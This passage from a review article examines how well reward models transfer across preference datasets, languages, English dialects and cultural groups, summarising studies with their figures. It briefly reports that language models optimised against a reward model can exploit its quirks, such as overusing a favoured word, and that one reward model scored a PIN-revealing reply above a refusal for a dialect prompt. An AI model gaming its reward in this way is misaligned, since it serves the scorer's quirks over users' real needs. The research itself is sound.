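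Finding the cause of the gap would require changing one thing at a time. For example, HelpSteer3's annotators could label Anthropic's pairs. If they mostly agreed with the crowdworkers and the HelpSteer3 model still failed on those pairs, the cause would be the unfamiliar texts. If they disagreed with the crowdworkers, part of the gap would come from a difference in judgement, and the model might be predicting its own annotators' choices correctly.

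### Keeping the model close to its starting point

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset pushes a model's internal representations towards features that are useful only for that dataset. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training and penalises the new model for moving away from it:

loss = preference loss + λ × distance from the frozen copy

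The distance is the average squared difference between the two models' internal values in the final layer, measured over the tokens of both answers. The researchers set λ to 0.0001 because larger values stopped the model from learning the preferences well. In a representative run, anchoring added about 14% to the training time, and the frozen copy isn't needed after training.

Anchoring reduced the average gap for models trained on the small model's labels from 6.37 to 5.45 points. This removed most of the extra loss caused by those labels, since the gap for models trained on the original labels was 5.22 points. Some individual improvements were larger. The accuracy of the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 rose from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful, about the same as with the original labels.

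The Qwen model's accuracy fell from 59.4% to 56.8% on the same pair of datasets. Neither a stronger penalty nor anchoring the middle layers solved the problem. Anchoring also lowered the Llama model's accuracy in the opposite direction, from Anthropic Helpful to HelpSteer3. Anchoring came closest to the target-trained model in 11 of the 24 combinations of model, source and target.

Another method in the comparison, SEAM, did much better on the difficult Qwen case. The large model writes reasons based on general principles, and the small model uses them to choose a label. SEAM reached 67.6% accuracy on Anthropic Helpful, 9 points more than training on HelpSteer3's original labels. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 itself fell to 64.2%, and Le and colleagues count this loss against the method. A developer who only wants to serve the target users might accept the loss, but SEAM was unreliable elsewhere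 and had the largest average gap, at 8.05 points.

The results give some support to the idea that models lose useful general features during training. Stopping training early and limiting how much of the model could change both recovered less of the loss on Anthropic Helpful than anchoring did. But the best anchored model was not the one that stayed closest to its starting point, so some change during training is useful. The Llama models also started from a version that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and anchoring presumably preserves some of the preferences that version had acquired.

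Le and colleagues also tested whether the losses matter when a reward model chooses between several answers. They gave Llama reward models sets of four answers from UltraFeedback and recorded how often each model ranked the best one first. Random guessing would do so 25% of the time. With labels from the small model and no anchoring, the model trained on UltraFeedback picked the best answer 53.6% of the time, and the model trained on HelpSteer3 did so 45.2% of the time. Anchoring raised the HelpSteer3 model's rate to 48.9%.

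### More data from the wrong source

A larger source dataset may not close the gap. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling their data raised accuracy on the same kind of summaries by about 1.1 points. Even if each doubling raised accuracy on the target just as much, recovering the 8.4 points lost on helpfulness would take nearly eight doublings, or about 200 times as much data.

More comparisons from the original dataset may not improve accuracy on another dataset at all. Shen and colleagues found that more data kept improving accuracy on unseen comparisons from the same dataset. For PKU-SafeRLHF, each doubling raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%. On RewardBench, which covers chat, reasoning and safety, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. Training on 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF beat training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF on this benchmark. The researchers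 don't name the category for that result, but it was probably safety, where PKU-SafeRLHF led at every size. HH-RLHF led on reasoning and UltraFeedback on chat.

PKU-SafeRLHF was the best of Shen and colleagues' four sources for one safety test, but in Le and colleagues' experiments it was the worse of the two available sources for both RAIL and Anthropic Harmless. The two studies used different models and versions of the data, but they suggest that a dataset's quality can only be judged for a specific target.

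### What overall accuracy can hide

Accuracy can also be a poor measure of label quality. Shen and colleagues randomly reversed labels and concluded that performance was unaffected until 30% to 40% were reversed, but their results at 30% varied by dataset. Models trained on UltraFeedback and the Chatbot Arena votes kept at least 92% of their best accuracy, while a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on HH-RLHF kept only 79%. If that model's best accuracy was 70%, it would have fallen to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

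Reward models tolerate random reversals because these weaken a preference without changing its direction. If a share p of raters prefers answer A and a share f of all labels is reversed at random, the share of labels favouring A becomes:

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

With p at 80% and f at 30%, this is 62%. The ideal score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49, but A still ranks first, as it would for any f below 50%, so the model still learns the right order with enough data.

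Real disagreement follows patterns that a model can learn. Suppose 30% of pairs are about medicine, and the source raters and target users disagree on all of these and no others, because the raters liked confident medical answers and the users want cautious ones. The medical labels are consistent with one another, so the model learns to favour confidence and ranks every medical pair wrongly for the target users. Even if it ranks every other pair correctly, its accuracy is 70% overall and zero on medical questions. If the same number of labels had been reversed at random instead, a model with enough data could have ranked every pair correctly.

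Disagreement can also depend on who the rater is, and an ordinary reward model isn't given this information. A minority's labels then have much the same effect as random errors, so a developer who sees a good overall score can't tell whether the outvoted labels were mistakes or a group's settled views. This is an inference from the flipping experiments, which did not study real minorities.

The average transfer gap also doesn't show how the loss is distributed across users. If a fifth of users disagree with the reward model on an extra quarter of pairs and everyone else is unaffected, accuracy falls by 25 points for those users but by only 5 points overall, which is about the average that Le and colleagues found. A 5-point loss for every user would produce the same average.

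Checking a reward model's predicted probabilities can reveal problems that its ranking accuracy doesn't show. When Zeng and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on all five of their datasets together, its average accuracy was 70.1%, slightly above the 69.3% for separate models. But its calibration error, the average mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual results, rose from 0.033 to 0.057. Calibration error can also fall when labels get worse. In one of Shen and colleagues' tests, randomly reversing 30% of UltraFeedback's labels cut the error on RewardBench from 0.183 to 0.086, because the noise made an overconfident model less confident.

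## Does a reward model trained in one language work in another?

Moving to another language changes the text of every prompt and answer, and usually the people who judge them. A developer with no comparisons in Turkish can collect some, translate an existing dataset, or apply an English reward model directly to Turkish answers. The last option costs almost nothing, and it can work because most reward models start from base models trained on text in many languages. A reward model trained only on English comparisons can therefore still process Turkish.

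The main evidence in favour of this kind of reuse comes from two studies in 2024.

### Summaries and dialogue

Wu and colleagues trained reward models in one language and used them to improve language models in another. For summarisation they used Seahorse, a dataset in which people rated summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. For dialogue they used OpenAssistant's rankings in English, Spanish and Russian. They applied the reward models through best-of-n for both tasks and through reinforcement learning for summarisation only.

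Native or advanced speakers then compared the new outputs with those of the same language model before this step, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. In the best cases, they preferred the new output slightly more than 70% of the time. These speakers judged only some language pairs, with 100 examples per pair for best-of-n (a margin of error of about nine points either way) and 250 for reinforcement learning. Two large language models, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, judged the other pairs. Their verdicts matched the human judges' 59% to 69% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another.

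Reusing a reward model also did slightly better than translating its training data. Across all 30 pairs of different source and target languages, drawn from six languages, the reused reward models had an average win rate of 58.8% as judged by PaLM 2, against 57.5% for reward models trained on machine translations of the same data. Reuse is also simpler, because one reward model can serve every target language.

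English was usually a good source language and most often the best. Wu and colleagues could not explain why some sources worked better than others. The amount of text in each language in the base model's training data did not predict how well a source worked, and neither did the number of ratings or any of 123 features of grammar and sound. But the sources ranked in a fairly similar order for each target language, so a developer can choose one by checking how well it has worked for other languages.

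Accuracy was also a poor guide to how well a reward model would work in another language. Some dialogue reward models predicted people's choices less well than a simple rule based on length. The Vietnamese reward model did little better on Vietnamese summaries than always guessing the most common rating, yet it improved summaries in other languages. The researchers' rankings of source languages by accuracy and by win rate were almost unrelated. A likely reason for the gains is that even a weak tendency to score better answers higher helps when a reward model is used to pick from many candidates.

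### Why a foreign reward model sometimes does better

In several cases, a reward model trained in another language gave better results than one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that the foreign model's quirks are harder to exploit. Suppose the preferred summaries in the Spanish data happen to contain "importante" unusually often. A Spanish reward model may learn to reward the word itself, and a language model optimised against it will then overuse it. A German reward model has similar quirks about German words, but a model writing in Spanish rarely produces those.

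They offer three pieces of evidence, all of them weak:

- Foreign reward models beat native ones less often when a native reward model was the judge than when GPT-4 or PaLM 2 was. A native judge with the same quirks would produce this pattern, but a reward model would probably favour outputs selected by its own scores in any case.
- Reward models trained on translated data did slightly worse than reused ones. They could have picked up quirks about words in the target language, but translation errors could also explain the difference.
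- The researchers tried to predict each reward model's scores from nothing but the words in a summary. Words accounted for 65% of the variation when the reward model was scoring its own language and 63% when it was scoring another.

The two-point difference in the last test is in the expected direction but very small. The researchers also found no clear relationship between how far a language model had moved from its starting point and how often it won. If exploiting quirks were a serious problem in these experiments, the models that had moved furthest would probably have done worse.

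### English comparisons against translated ones

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a more tightly controlled comparison in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They took 86,000 English comparisons from five datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model on each version, using two base models with 3 billion parameters, and tested the reward models on translations of RewardBench.

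The table shows the English reward model's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model trained in the test language, in percentage points. The averages include two further categories, difficult chat and safety.

| Test language | Average, Llama | Average, Qwen | Chat, Llama | Chat, Qwen | Reasoning, Llama | Reasoning, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3 | +2.6 | +7.2 | +2.0 | +6.9 | +5.4 |
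| Italian | +6.0 | +3.2 | +7.6 | +6.1 | +9.4 | +3.2 |
| Korean | +4.3 | +4.3 | +0.2 | +2.3 | +12.9 | +12.2 |
| Chinese | +4.6 | +2.8 | −14.0 | −11.1 | +26.7 | +16.9 |

The English reward model has the higher average in every row, but much of its lead comes from reasoning, which in RewardBench means mathematics and computer code. Without that category, its average lead falls from 4.0 points to 1.5, and in Chinese it trails by 2.8 points with Llama and 1.8 with Qwen. On ordinary Chinese chat, the English Llama model scored 54.7%, close to guessing, while the model trained on Chinese translations scored 68.7%, so the average would mislead a developer of a Chinese chat assistant.

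Machine translation can damage code and mathematical notation, so the reward models trained on translations may have learned reasoning from corrupted examples. Hong and colleagues did not test this. They argue instead that English training disturbs the base model less. To measure the disturbance, they gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and recorded its internal representation of each version. They arranged the five representations as the rows of a matrix and calculated:

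share = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

The σ values are the matrix's singular values, which measure how much of the representations lies along each of five independent directions. The largest is σ₁. A share of 1 means all five representations lie along one direction, so the model has lost most of what distinguished the languages. A share of 0.2 means they are spread evenly across the five directions.

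The English reward models stayed closest to their starting point on this measure, and the Korean ones moved furthest towards a single direction. The effect was stronger in the Llama models, which also gained more from English training. This fits Le and colleagues' finding that anchoring a reward model to its starting point usually helps it on new datasets. But the evidence is a correlation across a few languages and two base models, and poor translations could have caused both the larger shifts and the lower accuracy.

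Hong and colleagues also used their reward models to label answers from a larger Qwen chat model, then trained that model on the labels with DPO. Labels from the English reward model raised the chat model's win rate by up to 9.3 points, again as judged by a language model. In all four languages, they worked at least as well as labels from the reward model trained in the target language.

### What a translated benchmark measures

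Hong and colleagues took their training labels from English datasets and their test labels from an English benchmark, and kept both unchanged after translation, so their comparison included no preferences from Korean or Chinese speakers. The experiment shows that English comparisons are often more useful than machine translations of them, but it can't show how either would compare with judgements from Korean raters.

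Translated benchmarks have the same limit. They show whether a reward model still picks the originally preferred answer once the text is in another language, which mostly tests whether the model understands that language. Suppose local speakers would reverse 20% of the English labels. A reward model that reproduced every English label would score 100% on the translated benchmark but match only 80% of local choices. A model that matched every local choice would score 80% on the benchmark, so it would rank below the first model despite matching local preferences better.

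Wu and colleagues state that reuse assumes a good answer in English is still good when translated into Spanish. They consider this reasonable for most tasks, but expect it to fail where culture affects what counts as a good answer. Raters in different countries sometimes prefer different answers. Wu and colleagues' data are less exposed to this problem than a translated benchmark, because people rated the Seahorse summaries and ranked the OpenAssistant replies in each language.

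Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built M-RewardBench, the most widely used translated test, by running about 2,900 RewardBench comparisons through Google Translate into 23 languages. They removed prompts that depend on English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". This is sensible for a translated test, but people writing in Hindi will ask for Hindi rhymes, and the benchmark can't show how a reward model judges the answers.

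Gureja and colleagues also asked native speakers to choose between the translated answers. At first, the speakers agreed with the English labels on 84.1% of the Hindi examples, 86.7% of the Indonesian and 80.0% of the Spanish. After the researchers filtered and refined the data, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%. The researchers attribute most of the disagreements to annotation errors, in which a speaker chose a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. They discussed these cases with the annotators and updated the labels to match what the safety questions were meant to test.

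That is a reasonable way to repair a safety test with a fixed purpose, but it means the final figures aren't evidence that speakers of these languages prefer the same answers as the English raters. The first round is more informative, although bad translations and ordinary differences between individuals account for some of the 13% to 20% disagreement.

### How much accuracy do reward models lose in translation?

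Gureja and colleagues found that every reward model they tested did worse on translated text than on English. Generative reward models, which are language models asked to compare two answers in words, lost 3% on average. Models that output a score and models trained with DPO lost more than 8%, and the worst of them lost over 13%.

Averages over 23 languages hide larger drops in particular languages, tasks and models. One reward model, Tülu 2.5 13B, scored 75.2% in Portuguese but 56.3% in Hindi. Among the ten best models, the average loss was about 6 points for chat and for safety but 2.3 for reasoning, where the correct answer is the same in any language. Two of the ten lost more than 20 points on chat. Better translations of the benchmark raised scores by 1 to 3 points, so some of the measured loss came from translation quality rather than the reward models.

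Scores have risen considerably since 2024, when the best scoring model averaged 76.2% on M-RewardBench and the best model of any type, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 83.5%. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) report 88.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2, a scoring model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers trained it only on English preferences, but started from a multilingual Qwen model. Training on English-only preference data therefore does not have to cause losses as large as those of 2024.

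The CroCo researchers then used this reward model to improve two smaller chat models, EuroLLM-9B and the 3-billion-parameter Aya. Each chat model wrote 64 answers to every prompt. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average, and trained the chat model on these pairs with DPO. They expected this to work across languages because DPO uses only the ranking of the answers, so it doesn't matter if the reward model scores one language lower than another.

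With a Qwen model as judge, both chat models beat their earlier versions in all seven main languages, with win rates from 53.8% to 66.3%. The reward model is also from the Qwen family, so it and the judge may share some biases. With a judge from another developer, Mistral, the gains were smaller, and the improved Aya model won slightly less than half the time in Danish and English. The Mistral judge was also less accurate on M-RewardBench, so it isn't clear which result to trust. Zhang and colleagues did not ask human speakers to judge the answers.

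### Comparisons labelled by speakers of the language

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 allows a better test because its labels in other languages are not copied from English. It contains 8,063 comparisons in 13 languages, each judged by at least three fluent speakers (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*). Chinese accounts for 30% of the comparisons and Indonesian for 2%, or about 170. The researchers dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly, so the data probably understate how much speakers of the same language disagree.

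Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the multilingual comparisons and another on the English ones. They tested both on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which are both in English, so the results concern transfer into English rather than out of it. The multilingual model scored higher on RM-Bench (82.4% against 79.9%) and lower on JudgeBench (69.4% against 73.7%).

Answer length also affected the English model's accuracy more. When both answers were short, each model picked the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was made longer, accuracy fell by 24.8 points for the English model and 6.4 for the multilingual one. Language may not be the cause, because a different company supplied the multilingual annotators and the prompts came from a different source. The English model also trained a better chat model, raising a Llama model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult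 user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 69.8 after training with the multilingual one.

In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) ran tests in other languages, comparing English and multilingual versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron judge with several other generative reward models, including their own mR3, which they trained on 72 languages. They used M-RewardBench and IndoPref, a separate preference benchmark in Indonesian.

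| Model | Languages in judge training | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | No added judge training | 89.7% | 88.5% | 73.2% |
| R3 14B | English | 91.0% | 88.1% | 72.7% |
| Nemotron 49B, English | English | 88.7% | 88.3% | 69.6% |
| Nemotron 49B, multilingual | 13 | 89.6% | 89.0% | 68.4% |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 6 | 79.7% | 79.5% | 48.2% |
| mR3 14B | 72 | 90.8% | 89.2% | 74.1% |

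Training on more languages made little difference for the stronger models. The multilingual Nemotron scored 0.8 points higher than the English one on M-RewardBench but 1.2 points lower on IndoPref, even though its training data included Indonesian. Even mR3 scored less than a point higher than the ordinary Qwen model it started from on each test.

The gap between the last two columns is much larger. Models that score 88% or 89% on the translated benchmark score between 68% and 74% on IndoPref, and M-Prometheus falls to the level of guessing. A high score on M-RewardBench therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on other Indonesian comparisons. But the highest achievable accuracy may be lower on IndoPref, and the loss from transfer can't be measured without a reward model trained on similar Indonesian judgements.

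Anugraha and colleagues' training data may also limit what mR3 can learn about local preferences. Much of it consists of knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety questions. They kept an example only if a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, reached the labelled answer in all three set-ups, two of which had it reason in English. This filter removes mistakes, but it would also remove human choices that the larger model failed to predict, which are likely to include choices that depend on local taste.

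### Languages with little text

Most of this evidence concerns widely used languages. Wu and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for languages with less data, and Gureja and colleagues found that reward models generally did better in languages with more text available. A base model trained on little text in a language may not understand the answers it has to score, however good the comparisons are.

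*Relic* (2025) reports that open multilingual reward models are unreliable for Indic languages with little data, and tests a remedy that needs no new preference labels in those languages. The method selects comparisons from better-resourced languages that clearly distinguish good answers from bad, and shows them to the reward model with the pair it has to judge. For Bodo, a language of north-eastern India, this improved a small Llama reward model's accuracy by 12.8% compared with giving it no examples. The test used three existing datasets, including HH-RLHF, presumably in translation, so the gain is again in agreement with the original raters.

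The CroCo experiments also covered Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. The English-trained reward model helped EuroLLM beat its earlier version in all four, according to a language-model judge. These languages use the Latin alphabet and appear in the training data of European models, so they are easier cases than many other languages.

### Dialects of English

Reward models can also lose accuracy within one language. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak, and on what they call White Mainstream English. They took 1,843 non-code comparisons from RewardBench and used rules of grammar and pronunciation to convert the prompts and answers into AAL. They kept the original labels, as in the translated benchmarks.

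All 17 reward models were less accurate on the AAL versions. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, with a range of 1 to 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One model gave the higher score to a refusal when the question was in mainstream English, but to an answer that gave out a PIN when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

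When the prompt was in AAL, all 17 reward models also gave higher average scores to the mainstream English version of the reply than to the AAL version. A chat model trained with these scores would learn to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

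The converted text may have made the bias look stronger than it is. In an earlier check, students who spoke AAL rated text converted with the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping its meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural, so reward models might be penalising awkward writing as well as dialect. On 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets and their mainstream equivalents, six reward models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL and two showed no clear preference. These texts had no prompts and were not replies to anyone, so they are a poor match for what reward models normally score.

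Newer reward models also give mixed results. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten of them reasoning problems in both standard English and AAL, with the same correct answer after both versions of a problem. Eight gave significantly different scores to the two versions, but the differences were small and changed direction with the task. On average, the models scored the standard version higher for problems about algorithms and the AAL version higher for logic and planning.

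The two studies measured different things, so these results do not contradict the earlier ones. Yang changed the question and kept the answer the same. Only the score differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so a reward model could score every answer to an AAL question lower and still choose the same ones. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test is closer to practical use because it checks which of two answers the reward model would pick. They suggest collecting prompts and answers written by AAL speakers to settle how much of the loss comes from their conversion rules.

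## Do people in different countries and groups prefer different answers?

The smallest change of raters is from one set of workers to another in the same recruited pool. OpenAI tested this for InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the researchers divided their comparisons among five groups of labellers. They trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on four of the groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this with each group in turn. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by labellers they had not. (The appendix describing the test has the two figures the other way round. That is probably a slip, since a model should do better on people it has learned from.)

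The loss of 2.8 points is an eighth of the models' advantage over guessing. The five groups of contractors came from one pool, so none should be much harder to predict than the others, and the loss is a fair estimate of the transfer gap between them. This gap is about half the average that Le and colleagues found between datasets. But OpenAI had selected the contractors partly for agreement with its own researchers, so transferring to raters in another country is a harder test.

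### The same questions in five countries

Zhang and colleagues at Meta came close to the ideal comparison, in which different populations judge the same answers to the same prompts. Before building Community Alignment, they surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample matched the country's population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched on race. The 60 prompts were everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast or advice on stage fright, and professional translators put them into the local languages.

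Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and, for each, chose one of four short answers written by a Llama model. One was the model's default answer. The researchers selected the other three to express different values, with one at each end of a scale and a balanced one between them.

For 70% of the prompts, the scale was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey:

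- **Traditional to secular-rational.** The traditional end stresses religion, family ties, national pride and deference to authority. The secular-rational end stresses reason, individual autonomy and openness to social change.
- **Survival to self-expression.** The survival end stresses economic and physical security, and goes with low trust in outsiders. The self-expression end stresses tolerance, the environment, gender equality and a say in public decisions.

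The two scales account for over 70% of the differences between countries in the World Values Survey, so national differences in taste had a good chance of showing up on them.

Each secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, each balanced choice 0.5, and each traditional or survival choice 0. A person's position on each scale was the average of their scores on that scale. Someone who chose four secular-rational answers, three balanced and three traditional would score (4 + 1.5 + 0) / 10 = 0.55.

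In all five countries, most people scored near the middle, and a substantial share fell into each of the four combinations of values. The distributions were similar across countries, even though the same scales separate countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompts were too ordinary. The survey asks about God, abortion and national pride, and few people's views on those subjects affect how they want a chatbot to answer an ordinary question, such as one about the Normans.

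The similarity between countries is better established than the size of the spread within them. Zhang and colleagues excluded every prompt where a participant chose the default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time. If the prompts were evenly divided between the two scales, an American's score on each is based on about three choices. Someone who made three random choices would score below 0.2 or above 0.8 about 30% of the time, so some of the variety within each country is probably due to chance. Chance has much less effect on averages over thousands of people.

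Countries did differ in how often participants chose the default answer: 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Differences in values may explain little of this, because the prompts and answers were first written in English and translation may have made the default less appealing. Careless answering would also pull the figure towards 25%, the rate expected if participants chose at random among four answers. Even in India, the default may have been the most popular single answer, because the other three shared the remaining 65%. In that case, a reward model trained on American choices would still rank the most popular answer first for Indian users, but would wrongly predict most of their choices.

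### When people choose their own topics

Participants in the five-country survey judged answers to questions they had not asked, whereas Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people write their own for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and held six conversations each. Two could be about anything, two concerned the participant's values, and two were about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

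Groups differed somewhat in what they asked about. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people raised elections and travel more often than younger people, and participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans. After allowing for the type of conversation, 11% of the links the researchers tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. People from different backgrounds still asked many of the same questions. When the researchers grouped near-identical prompts, 84% of the groups came from people at least as diverse as a random draw of participants. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. People who asked the same question still disagreed about the answers.

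The ranking of the 21 models also changed with the participants' region. PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. These shifts are hard to interpret. When Kirk and colleagues drew 100 participants at random, regardless of region, the order of the top ten models changed noticeably from one draw to the next. The rankings also depended on the topic of conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial topics and poorly on unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Participants in different regions could therefore rank the models differently because they chose different topics, even if their tastes were the same.

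In the US sample, even the most popular model came first in only 45% of the comparisons in which it appeared, usually against three others.

The researchers also simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew panels of 100 people from the US sample, found the model each panel rated highest, and measured how well it suited the whole sample and particular groups within it. When only men chose, the outcome tended to be worse for everyone else. When only white participants chose, average satisfaction across the whole sample was slightly higher than with a representative panel, but participants who were not white were less satisfied.

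### Judgements of safety and offence

PRISM has only one rater for each conversation, so it can't show how two groups judge the same text. Safety studies can make that comparison because they often collect dozens of ratings per item. But they record whether a reply is acceptable rather than which of two replies is better, so they are only indirect evidence about preference data.

Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues had raters in the US and India judge 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies (*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, 2023). Forty raters answered 24 safety questions about the final reply in each conversation. The raters split almost evenly between safe and unsafe on roughly a quarter of the conversations. A typical dataset, with three to five raters per item and a single majority label, would hide much of this disagreement.

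The Indian raters disagreed with one another more than the Americans did. Based on the published distances, a pair of Americans differed on about one of 24 answers, and a pair of Indians on a little over two. But the raters came from two recruitment platforms, and the platform seemed to matter about as much as the country. Indians from the first platform differed from each other on about 1.6 answers, as did Americans from the second. The difference between platforms was not statistically significant, and a few unusual raters could have produced it, because the second platform supplied only 12 people from each country.

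Individuals also changed their minds. The researchers repeated the exercise after four months, and 19 people took part both times. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Some apparent disagreement between people or countries is therefore inconsistency within a single person.

These conversations became part of DICES, a public dataset with ratings from 173 people in the two countries. In a second part of the dataset, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work and compared the majority view of the rest with the verdict of in-house safety experts. The two differed on 34% of conversations, and in nearly all of these the experts called a reply unsafe that the majority had passed. The experts also write the rating guidelines,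 so training and role probably explain much of the gap. Groups of raters can evidently differ widely without coming from different countries.

A person's group may also affect their ratings only in combination with another factor. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) statistically analyzed safety ratings and found that ethnicity had no effect by itself, but mattered in combination with gender or the severity of the harm. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Comparing all Asian raters with all white raters could miss both effects because they go in opposite directions.

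Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries for *D3CODE*, grouped the countries into eight regions, and had each person rate 40 English social media comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

Agreement was low everywhere. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 among people from the same region and from 0.09 to 0.11 between people from different regions. North Americans scored 0.14 with each other and 0.11 with outsiders, a statistically significant difference. In the region covering China and its neighbours, both scores were 0.09, so people there agreed with outsiders as much as with each other. The researchers had deliberately picked many disputed comments, which lowers all these scores, but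 region explained only a little of the remaining disagreement.

Majorities in different regions disagreed most about comments that mention religious, sexual or gender groups. One such comment complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. Majorities in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, while majorities in the Indian region, East Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe did not. Few people would guess this split from general ideas about liberal and conservative societies.

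### How much of the variation lies between groups?

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, applied one statistical method to eight datasets, including these three. They began with a model that divides each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + rater's strictness + item's severity + remainder

They then added the rater's cultural zone, a group of countries with similar values in the World Values Survey, and measured how much of the variation in strictness between raters it accounted for. They did the same for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

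| Dataset | Material | Variation in strictness explained by cultural zone | Explained by age, gender and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Conversations on topics the raters chose | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| DICES (990 conversations) | Provoked chatbot replies | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| D3CODE | Social media comments | 5.2% | 0.8% (no data on ethnicity) |

Across all eight datasets, cultural zone explained an average of 5.1% of the variation in strictness, while about 95% was between people in the same zone. The figure was 18.4% in CulturalFrames, a dataset about stereotypes in AI-generated images, and averaged 3.2% in the other seven. Raters from each culture judged a separate set of images in CulturalFrames, so differences between the images may explain some of the effect there. In six of the eight datasets, cultural zone still improved the predictions after the researchers accounted for demographics,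 so the effect is real, though small.

For preference data, even that 5% may matter less, because a rater who is stricter about both answers in a pair still chooses the same one. A measure of general strictness also doesn't capture disagreements about particular answers. Two cultures could be equally strict on average while one objects to jokes about religion and the other to jokes about foreigners.

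Saakyan and colleagues therefore also looked for items that only one group considers unsafe. They divided countries into quadrants by which side of each Inglehart–Welzel scale they fall on. For each item, they estimated the probability that most people in each quadrant would call it unsafe, and flagged the item if it was more likely than not that exactly one quadrant would. One comment in D3CODE attacked the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

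The method flagged 13.1% of the DICES conversations, 10.9% of the D3CODE comments, and about 10% of items overall. If a dataset's raters all came from the other three quadrants, these items would probably be labeled "safe".

The 10% is a rough figure. The researchers accepted a quadrant with as few as three raters, and groups that small often differ by chance. Suppose two groups of three come from a single population in which 40% of people find an item unsafe. The rule would flag that item about one time in five. Most items had more raters, which reduces the problem. With a stricter threshold of 70% probability, the share of flagged items fell to about 3%. The rule can also miss real differences, because it ignores items on which two quadrants object and two do not.

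Both sets of results can be true. A person's culture is a weak predictor of how strict they are in general, but on a minority of items, often about religion, sexuality or identity, whole populations may reach opposite verdicts. A reward model could lose only a few points of accuracy in a new country and still misjudge what most users there prefer on those subjects.

### Story morals in 14 languages

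Culture might have more influence on open-ended interpretation than on ratings of chatbot replies. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) tested this with plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country. They machine-translated every summary into 14 languages and had three people per language write the moral of each story, which gave 588 morals.

One study took morals that people drew from the same story and used software to score how similar each pair was in meaning. Pairs from different languages scored 0.42 on average. Pairs from the same language scored only 0.011 higher, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Two Koreans were about as likely to draw different lessons from a story as a Korean and a Brazilian.

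In a second study, people read one of five stories and chose the better of two morals. The morals varied in whether they came from the reader's own language and country, and in whether they belonged to that story or a different one. Readers strongly preferred morals that fitted the story, and only slightly preferred those from their own culture. Each type of comparison had 210 judgements, giving a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points, so a slight preference is hard to tell from none.

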